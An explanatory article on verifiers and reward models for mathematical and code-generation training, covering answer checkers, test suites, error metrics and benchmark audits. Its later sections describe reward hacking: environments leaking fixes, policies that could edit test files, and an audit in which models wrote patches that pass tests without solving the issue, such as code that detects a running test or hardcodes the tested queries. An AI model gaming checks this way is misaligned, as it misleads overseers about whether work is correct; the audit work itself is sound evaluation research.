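# Reward models and verifiers for code generation and mathematical reasoning

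## What a verifier or reward model does for a policy model

A verifier judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. In code generation and mathematical reasoning, it checks the solutions that a policy model produces. The policy model is the language model that developers want to improve. A verifier can be a few lines of code that compare a final answer with an answer key, a test suite that runs a program, a proof checker, or a second language model that reads the solution.

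A reward model is a trained verifier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes a problem and a piece of reasoning and returns a score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Researchers train reward models because they can score attempts at problems that lack the reference answer or prepared tests an automatic checker needs. However, the score is only an estimate. Researchers evaluate a verifier by comparing it with an oracle, a judgement they assume is always right, which in practice often comes from a human expert or a much more thorough set of tests.

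Developers use the score either to select among the outputs of an unchanged policy or to update the policy's weights. To select, they can have the policy write, say, 16 solutions and return the one with the highest score (best-of-n). They can also score unfinished solutions, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. To update the weights, they can train the policy further on only its high-scoring solutions, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the policy attempts a problem several times and each update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. When an automatic checker provides the score, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is often run with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the others on the same problem.

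Choosing among candidate answers takes computation on every question, since the policy has to write all the candidates and the verifier has to score them. Training takes computation in advance, and afterwards the policy can answer alone. Training also requires a more accurate verifier, because the policy drifts towards whatever earns a reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies everything the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

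### Why checking can be easier than solving, and where it is not

Verifiers and reward models are useful because judging a solution is often much easier than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in and almost no time to check.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) briefly gives the general argument behind the example. A verifier can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and checking each one until one passes, so the gap between generating and checking is the computation this search takes. Whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, without such a search, is the open problem known as P versus NP. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that for some language generation tasks, checking takes polynomial time but generation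 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem with quickly checkable solutions. A policy model helps because it proposes far better candidates than blind enumeration would. If one in fifty of its solutions is right, finding a correct one with an exact checker takes about fifty attempts on average.

When a verifier is approximate rather than exact, choosing by its score raises the expected quality of the result but does not guarantee that the result is correct.

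Much of the ease of checking answers in mathematics and programming comes from work that someone did beforehand, such as writing an answer key or test cases. Wei gives the example of a competition problem, which is trivial to check with the answer key. Without a key, some problems are about as hard to check as to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, more or less requires adding them again.

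The asymmetry can even run the other way when a problem has many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses the task of producing two graphs that are not isomorphic, that is, not the same network under different labels. Anyone can do this by drawing one graph with three edges and another with four. Deciding whether an arbitrary pair is isomorphic is a much harder matter. (The paper calls it NP-hard, which is more than anyone has proved.)

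*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models checked their own solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems step by step. The share of steps on which their judgments agreed with human annotators was consistently higher than the share they had got right when solving. A verifier that approved every step would agree with the annotators only on the correct steps, so the higher agreement reflects some real ability to spot errors, but it doesn't establish how much.

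Training a model to solve problems does not reliably make it better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems, then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy barely changed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (45.6% to 46.0%) and fell for the 3-billion one (59.8% to 55.2%). Training the models only to judge raised those figures to 62.3% and 65.7%, and these models solved problems about as well as the ones trained to solve them. The 7-billion model fits the paper's thesis less well, because training it to solve improved its judging from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training it to judge did (69.5%).

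Long prose proofs are the standard hard case for a verifier. One wrong claim in the middle can make the whole proof unsound even if every later step is locally valid. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that such an error can be invisible on the surface. A checker therefore has to examine every claim, with nearly the expertise needed to write the proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) observes that checking Olympiad proofs still relies mainly on expert inspection, which is expensive to scale. Model judges are cheaper, but *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that their verdicts on university-level proofs correlate poorly with those of experts.

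Policy models can now write such proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Only about 300 of the results were in a form that a computer can check, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* cites researchers who expect human validation to take years. Later that month the company announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, but withheld the text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the committee in charge of the proof "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before release.

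A program with no specification is hard to verify for a different reason, which is that nothing defines what counts as correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gives the everyday example of autocomplete, where the tool must choose one completion to show from the user's description, without any tests. Somebody has to read the code, and Wei lists following another person's data-processing program among the tasks that take as long to check as to do. Models can judge the code instead, but its appearance influences their verdicts. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), additions that made wrong code look more complex led model judges to accept it.

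### The 2021 experiment

Much of the later work on trained verifiers for mathematics follows a design from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team had human writers compose 8,500 grade-school word problems, the GSM8K dataset, and set 1,000 of them aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The models of the time did badly on them, and accuracy improved only slowly with model size. Extrapolating from GPT-3 models of several sizes, the team estimated that an 80% score would require 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

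First the team trained a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the problems and their written solutions. They stopped after two epochs (passes through the data) because further training made the generator's samples too similar. Next the generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the team labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Finally they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. It started from the generator's weights and output a probability of correctness after every token, so it had to track the reasoning throughout the solution. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

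With 6 billion parameters in each of its two models, this system slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that was trained on the same problems and gave one answer to each test question. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to making the model about 30 times larger. OpenAI's announcement reported that the system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

The figure of 30 refers to model size and is not a saving in computation. The computation needed to process a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so generating 100 solutions with the small generator and reading each with an equally small verifier takes about seven times as much computation as generating one solution with the large model.

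Several of the paper's secondary findings have held up well. With too little training data, the verifier did not help, probably because it memorized final answers instead of learning to recognize sound reasoning. Enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the verifier, so the team suspected that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues. Drawing more samples improved accuracy only up to about 400 per problem, after which accuracy began to fall. The team's explanation is that a large enough search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

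GSM8K has since become much easier for models. *Generative Verifiers* reports a rise from 73% to 93.4% on it with a verifier that writes out its check in words, and QEDBENCH says current models have saturated elementary benchmarks like this one.

### Measuring a verifier's errors

Suppose a policy model writes 100 solutions, of which 30 are correct, and a verifier sorts them like this:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
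|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong solutions | 7 | 63 | 70 |

The 7 wrong solutions that the verifier accepted are false positives, and the 3 correct ones that it rejected are false negatives. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 27 out of 30, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, here 7 out of 70, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 27 out of 34, or 79%. Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.8.

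Precision matters to someone who picks one of the accepted solutions at random, because it is the chance that the solution is correct. The verifier raises that chance from 30% to 79%. But precision also depends on how hard the problems are. If the same verifier, with the same two error rates, checks 1,000 solutions to harder problems and only 50 are correct, it accepts 45 correct solutions and 95 wrong ones, so precision drops to 32%.

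J stays at 0.8 in both cases. It is 1 for an oracle, 0 for a verifier that accepts at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong solutions at a higher rate than correct ones. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a verifier that rejected all of the original 100 solutions would be right 70% of the time but have a J of 0. In training, if acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection 0, correct solutions earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, and J is the difference. Gupta and Joshi show that J scales the learning signal if the verifier's errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. Real errors often depend on other things too, such as format.

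These counts also depend on what "correct" means. Cobbe and colleagues labeled solutions by their final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through flawed reasoning counted as correct. If the aim is valid reasoning, that solution is a false positive.

The policy needs a measure of its own. pass@1 is the chance that one sampled solution is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. Trying k samples once per problem gives a noisy estimate, so the Codex paper draws a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and computes

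pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k solutions drawn from the n are all wrong, and the final figure is an average over problems. For the 100 solutions above, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 84%.

pass@k describes a policy with an oracle at its side, since somebody has to recognize the correct solution among the k. On HumanEval, the Codex paper's set of 164 programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100. A further-trained version, Codex-S, shows how much hangs on the choosing. It solved 37.7% with a single sample. Picking, out of 100, the sample to which the model itself gave the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%, and picking one that passed the benchmark's own tests raised it to 77.5%. A verifier that only chooses among samples has to work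 within that range.

### The kinds of verifier

Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by what they compare a solution with. The table broadly follows their grouping, with a separate row for reward models that output only a score.

| Kind | Compares the solution with | Cost | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | A reference answer | Very low, once someone has supplied the answer | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
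| Test suite | Expected results on chosen inputs | Running the program in isolation; writing good tests | Accepts wrong programs that the tests fail to catch |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and the rules of logic | Writing the statement and the proof in a formal language | Accepts a valid proof of a statement that misrepresents the problem |
| Reward model, score only | Patterns learned from labelled solutions | Training, then one reading per solution | Varies from model to model |
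| Generative verifier | The problem and often a reference answer, by written reasoning | Higher, since a model writes a text for every verdict | Accepts wrong solutions |

The last column gives tendencies, which have exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its family. For example, test suites that check too little accept wrong programs, while the faulty tests that language models write tend to reject correct ones.

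## Checking final answers in mathematics

Most training on mathematics problems uses a rule-based answer checker as the verifier. The checker is a short program that extracts the final answer from the response, rewrites it in a standard form (normalisation) and tests whether it equals the reference answer. Each of these steps can cause the checker to reject a correct answer, and a loose comparison can cause it to accept a wrong one.

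### A rule-based checker, step by step

Extracting the final answer can be hard because a long response may contain intermediate results, revisions and several candidate answers. Developers usually instruct the policy to put its answer in a LaTeX box, and the program takes the contents of the last box. A correct solution without a box receives no reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

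Normalisation removes differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs or the comma in 12,000, but the programmer has to foresee each one. LaTeX, for example, has two common commands for fractions that print 1/2 at different sizes, and a program that handles only one will reject the other.

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the policy answers 0.5. A string comparison rejects this answer. A numerical comparison converts 1/2 to 0.5 and accepts it, but it needs a tolerance because many fractions have no exact finite decimal form. With a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, it accepts 0.33333 for 1/3 and rejects 0.333.

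Checking an answer that contains variables requires algebra. If the reference is (a+5)(b+2) and the policy answers ab+2a+5b+10, a symbolic algebra library such as SymPy can subtract one from the other and simplify the result to zero. This works only if the library can parse both expressions, and it shows only whether they are equal. If the task was to factorise, the expanded answer is wrong even though it equals the reference, and a program that compares the two expressions without using the question cannot detect the error. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in problems that require a simplified expression, where both rule-based tools and language models tend to accept any equivalent formula.

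### How many correct answers the rules reject

Measuring false negatives normally requires someone to decide which rejected answers were correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, so every rejection is a proven false negative. Similarly, adding 1 to a reference answer makes it wrong, so any acceptance is a proven false positive.

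Xin applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's library for comparing mathematical answers. The other two were a string normaliser derived from the DeepSeek-Math project and a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then SymPy. Sets and intervals are rare in existing datasets, so 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic.

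| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Without synthetic answers | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% | Unreduced fractions it fails to parse |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 84.1% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | Whitespace and punctuation |

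Each checker was scored only on the kinds of input it nominally supports, which came to 22,953 pairs for the plain configuration of Math-Verify and 31,266 for the default one, so Xin is not quite right to describe the 41-point spread as arising on identical inputs. If the synthetic answers are left out, the string normaliser loses its lead and the spread narrows to 31 points, which is still large for programs that supposedly do the same job. The cascade accepted every equivalent answer on which it returned a verdict, but it returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7%. A training run that treats a missing verdict as zero reward still penalises those correct answers.

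Many of the rejections have trivial causes. Both configurations of Math-Verify reject a LaTeX 1/2 if a full stop or a line break follows it. Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the default configuration's failures, and Xin concludes that the cause is careless string handling and not, as people had assumed, the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. The figure is that high partly because half of all the pairs in the test were whitespace and punctuation variants. The default configuration rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so it handles sets just as badly, but the test contained fewer of them. How much either problem matters in training depends on how often a policy writes such answers, which the audit did not measure.

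The audit also found that the cascade gives false positives for off-by-one errors when the answer is large. Because of the relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 described above, it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer for references of 10,000 or more and none for smaller ones, while the other three checkers rejected them all. Being off by one is a typical mistake in counting problems with large answers, so a tolerance meant for rounded decimals should not apply to whole numbers.

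The largest count of wrongly rejected answers among real outputs comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, then checked the responses with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then compared these with the reference answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. The team checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

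The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. The policy wrote about a million responses, so if most of the others were correct and accepted, the false negative rate is nearer 10%. Two studies that Gupta and Joshi summarise found similar rates. Cai and colleagues measured 10.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with no wrong answers accepted, and the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average.

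### Language models as answer checkers

A language model can read the question, the response and the reference answer and judge whether the two answers agree. It needs no list of permitted formats, and it can recognise "one hundred" as 100. A large general model does this fairly well but is expensive. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge a test set of 6,122 responses. At that price, judging the responses in a small training run with 5,000 problems, eight attempts at each and 12 passes through the data would cost about $1,000.

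Chen and colleagues trained small models specifically to check final answers. They collected responses from 19 language models, had GPT-4o and human annotators label them, and added versions of the answers in other notations. The resulting xVerify models have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and output only "correct" or "incorrect". On the mathematics part of the team's test set, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 96.44% of the time, compared with 86.70% for Math-Verify and 95.80% for GPT-4o.

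CompassVerifier is a similar family of models, but Liu and colleagues tested it on much harder cases. They started with more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which several small models agreed, then those on which a larger model gave the same verdict under different prompts. Human annotators labelled the rest. On the mathematics items of the resulting benchmark, VerifierBench, the 32-billion-parameter CompassVerifier was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 66.6% for GPT-4.1 and 64.3% for an 8-billion-parameter xVerify model. Each team's verifier scored best on the test that team had built, and a verifier's accuracy means little without knowing how its makers chose the test cases.

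General language models without special training can be considerably worse than rules at checking answers. Cai and colleagues found that a language model used as a verifier on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its Youden's index was therefore 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker on the same benchmark.

### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

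Two separate teams have published benchmarks for such verifiers named VerifyBench. *VerifyBench* by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning and sorts its questions by whether the answer is a number, an expression, multiple choice or text. It has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. Math-Verify scored 83.60% on numbers and 72.00% on expressions, but 8.60% on text and 45.90% overall. A checker that rejected everything would score 50% on this balanced set, so answers that the tool could not parse were presumably counted as errors. Qwen3-32B, a general model, reached 95.80%.

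These results depend heavily on the reference answer. Without it, the accuracy of one model, Llama 4 Scout, fell from 90.01% to 73.95%.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. GPT-4o, the best model they tested on this set, was right just over 72% of the time. That is only slightly better than rejecting every response, which would have scored 70.9% because 709 of the responses are wrong. Specialized training helps, with Liu and colleagues reporting 89.7% on the same set for their largest CompassVerifier.

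*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A single model, QwQ-32B, wrote all the responses, and experts labelled them. The team varied whether the verifier received the whole response or only the boxed answer, and whether it had room to reason before giving its verdict. Overall, they found that specialised verifiers are more accurate, while general models recognise more of the correct answers.

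That conclusion fits mathematics poorly. When given the whole response, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify model was right 81.58% of the time but accepted only 55.80% of correct answers, compared with 96.50% in chemistry. Qwen3-14B, a general model allowed to reason, was right 85.39% of the time and accepted 80.11% of correct answers. A verifier built to correct the false negatives of rule-based checking can evidently produce many of its own on harder material.

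### What a better checker adds in training

TinyV combines the two approaches by running a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on answers that the rule-based checker rejects. This saves computation, but the model can only add acceptances. Suppose the rules accept 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones, which gives a Youden's index of 0.90, and the model accepts 80% of the correct answers that the rules reject. The combination then accepts 98% of correct answers. The index rises to 0.93 if the model also accepts 5% of wrong answers, but falls to 0.88, below that of the rules alone, if it accepts 10%. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

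Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO, once using Prime Verifier's verdicts alone and once with TinyV added. Adding TinyV raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% for the general model and from 57.17% to 59.97% for the mathematics model, while each training step took about 6% longer. They argue that false negatives prevent the model from learning from some hard problems, because under GRPO a problem contributes nothing to the update when all attempts get the same reward. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight attempts on about half of the problems, whereas the language-model annotators judged all eight incorrect on only 35%.

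However, most of the improvement comes from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, whose 250 problems the team picked because their answers are hard to check. The general model gained 10 points on it and an average of 0.2 points on the other three benchmarks (the specialised model gained 1.6 on those three). Prime Verifier graded those three, which may favour a policy trained on its verdicts. But the training problems were ones on which the rules had made mistakes, so TinyV would have fewer mistakes to correct on an ordinary training set.

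Results for the other verifiers are similar. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify beat Math-Verify by nearly 10 points as a classifier, but by only 0.8 points when researchers used the two as rewards. Liu and colleagues report that policies trained with CompassVerifier also beat those trained with Math-Verify. One likely reason for the small gains is that a policy can learn to write its answers in the form the rules accept, which leaves a more tolerant checker less to correct. Another is that random errors mostly slow learning down.

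An inaccurate model verifier can make the policy worse, though. In training runs by Yan and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it was at the start, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Replacing a rule-based checker with a model is therefore risky unless someone has measured the model's accuracy on answers like the ones the policy will write.

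### Wrong reference answers

All of these checkers depend on the answer key being correct. If the key is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly will reject every correct solution to that problem and accept any solution that reaches the same wrong answer. Its Youden's index on that problem is zero or negative. An incomplete key does less damage. If a problem has several valid answers and the key lists only one, the checker rejects the others.

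Nobody has a good overall estimate of how common wrong reference answers are in mathematics. Xu and colleagues found three while looking for something else. Liu and colleagues found enough faulty items, including questions with wrong standard answers, to give them a separate label, "invalid". They also use this label for truncated and endlessly repeating responses.

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates from related tasks. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on individual solution steps. In a sample of problems that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors. They also describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately built a set of bad labels from model answers that had been marked wrong. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, and had been marked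 wrong because the original reference was incomplete or the equivalence check failed.

A model verifier could in principle detect a wrong reference answer by solving the problem itself, but developers train it to compare answers with the reference. The better it does this, the more faithfully it reproduces the reference's mistakes. In the comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, the only remedy that worked for wrong references was re-checking them, which is tedious.

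### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A policy asked to simplify 16/64 might cancel the two sixes and answer 1/4. The method is invalid but the answer is correct, so every checker in this section that can parse the fraction should accept it. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options also earns the full reward a quarter of the time.

A verifier that sees the whole response may still not check the reasoning. xVerify reads all of it, but mainly to find the final answer. The annotators who labelled its training data were told to compare that answer with the reference, and to mark a matching response wrong only in special cases, such as when the response had nothing to do with the question. The near-zero false positive rates of rule-based checkers use the same convention. They count a solution that gets the right answer by cancelling the sixes as correct, so they don't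 measure how often the reasoning was sound.

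## Checking programs by running tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, whereas an answer checker examines only the final answer of a solution. Two programs that are written very differently get the same verdict if they behave alike on the test inputs, so unexpected formats cause less trouble than they do in mathematics. The difficulty is instead in choosing the inputs, because a test doesn't show how the program behaves on any others.

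### From a test run to a reward

The checker first puts the program into an isolated environment, usually a container with its own files and limits on time and memory. Isolation protects the machine from code that nobody has read, and the limits stop an endless loop from holding up the training run. Then the checker runs the tests one by one. In a programming competition, a test is an input text with an expected output text. For a single function, a test is usually an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. For example, an assertion can check that the function returns 2 as the median of 3, 1 and 2. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure. If a problem has several correct outputs, comparing texts is not enough, so someone has to write a small program that judges the outputs for that problem.

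The environment also has to hide the answers from the policy, which is easy to get wrong. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that one widely used set of training tasks exposed the correct fix in the project's version history, and that another returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. It also reports that 305 fixes were merged across 114 repositories of training environments during a single run. A policy that can edit the test files can pass even more easily.

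Developers turn test results into a reward in one of two ways. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The other kind is the fraction of tests passed.

Suppose the task is to write a median function, and all three tests use lists of odd length. A program that sorts the list of n numbers and returns the element at index n // 2, counting from 0, passes all three. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, although the median is 2.5. The tests miss this error, so the program earns the full reward every time the policy writes it. If someone adds a fourth test with a list of even length that exposes the error, the all-or-nothing reward drops to 0 and the share of tests passed drops to 0.75.

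Rewarding the share of tests passed is useful on hard problems. If all eight attempts at a problem fail at least one test, an all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO nothing to compare, while the share still favours the attempts that pass the most tests. But it also rewards wrong programs, by an amount that depends on which tests are chosen. With nine odd-length lists and one even-length list, the faulty median function would earn 0.9. Adding tests reduces this problem, but only a proof about the program can cover every possible input.

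### How tests first selected programs

Before tests became a common training reward, researchers used them to choose among programs a model had written. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) did this for competition problems, whose statements include a few example tests. The system generated a very large number of programs per problem and discarded those that failed the examples. Too many remained to submit, and many were equivalent. So a second model wrote more inputs, without expected outputs, and the system clustered programs that gave identical outputs on them. It then submitted one program from each of the largest clusters, up to ten. Programs in large clusters are more likely to be correct because correct programs all give the same outputs, while incorrect ones tend to fail in different ways.

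CodeT, a Microsoft method from the same year, needs no example tests. The model writes both the programs and the tests, including the expected outputs, and either may be wrong. CodeT therefore groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. If 50 programs pass the same 6 tests and another 30 pass the same 15, the smaller group scores higher, 450 to 300. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake in both the programs and the tests. For example, a model that uses the wrong definition of the median for even-length lists will write faulty functions and tests that those functions pass.

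### More tests, lower scores

HumanEval, the programming benchmark from the Codex paper, has few tests per problem. In 2023 the EvalPlus project generated many more inputs and ran the benchmark's reference solutions to get the expected outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that this 80-fold increase in tests lowered measured pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%. Many programs that had passed the original tests therefore failed the added ones.

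EvalPlus did the same for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, adding an average of 105.4 tests per task to the original 3.1. But failing an added test does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points to documented cases in which the reference solution or the new test was at fault. Zhang also trained a small Qwen model on the original MBPP tests and collected 2,821 programs that had earned the reward but failed the added tests. Judged by written rules, about 48% of them were actually wrong, compared with 45% and 63% for two other models. Counting every program that a larger suite rejects as a false positive of the smaller one can therefore overstate the number of false positives by a factor of two. The Qwen model ended only 0.2 points behind one trained on the added tests.

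### Correct patches that the tests reject

Fixing a bug in a large software project differs from writing a short function, because the model has to find the right place in thousands of files and avoid breaking anything else. A language model set up as a software agent reads files, runs commands and edits code to produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the existing files.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the standard benchmark for this work. Each task consists of a bug report or feature request (an issue) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the reference solution is the patch the project's developers accepted. Some of the project's tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix, and the others check that existing functions still work. A patch counts as correct only if it passes all of these tests, so one faulty test can cause a good patch to be rejected.

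OpenAI tried to remove such faults in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found that 59.4% of the 138 still had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

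The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only one particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that isn't in the description. One accepted patch had fixed three separate issues in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

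The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are one reason a model fails, so they are probably more common in this group than in the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. It would also mostly miss tests that accept wrong patches, because those tests make problems easier to pass.

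OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This time an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts across the whole set and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers per task independently reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken.

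Overly strict tests and missing requirements turned up again, along with tests that check too little, which are easy to overlook because nothing visibly fails. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents named them in only 4.1%.

### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for weak tests by trying to get wrong patches past them. The sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two of its 12 projects. For each task, a language model received the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the accepted patch. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

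Rajan ran these patches against the real tests. When a patch passed, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the accepted patch. A task counted as vulnerable if a passing patch behaved differently on at least one input.

| Attacker | Vulnerable tasks | Vulnerable on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
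| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the accepted patch (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some passing patches blatantly special-case the tests. One behaves correctly only when it detects that a particular test function is running. Another sets its security options only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

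These rates depend on the attacker as much as on the tests, since a stronger model more than doubled the rate on the same tasks. The middle column probably overstates the number of wrong patches, because a patch can differ from the accepted one on some obscure input and still be a valid fix. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and considered them real hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16%. The last row is closest to the situation of a policy in training, which does not see the solution.

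The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4. That figure included three tasks where the only "wrong" patches that passed were actually the accepted fix. An attacker that has not seen the solution often writes the accepted fix, and 31% of the passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote in that condition matched it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often correct, and the model may also be reproducing the fix from its training data.

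Deliberate attacks show which wrong patches the tests accept, but a policy that is trying to fix the bug may rarely produce such patches. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches from a public dataset used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each had entered the dataset because it passed its tests, and each differed in wording from the reference fix. On a case that the issue describes, 19.4% of them behaved differently from the reference. A reviewing model judged most of these differences harmless but 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong. That share ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how the verdicts of two reviewing models are combined. The same kind of check found 5.4% and 2.3% in two other training sets. No person confirmed any of these verdicts, but the patches judged wrong include some with real consequences, such as one that stops a login service from requiring an encrypted connection.

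Repairing a benchmark by hand can still leave tests that accept wrong patches. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of their 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 try to pass the tests with wrong patches on 100 tasks from the repaired version, and it succeeded on 23. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries that the tests use.

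### Tests written by models

Developers increasingly have language models write the tests, because writing them by hand is slow and expensive. A model can easily produce inputs, either by listing edge cases such as an empty list or a negative number, or by writing a program that generates thousands of random inputs. Each input also needs an expected result, which is harder because it requires knowing the right answer. EvalPlus took the expected results from a reference solution. Without a reference, the model has to work out each result itself, and any mistake produces a test that rejects correct programs.

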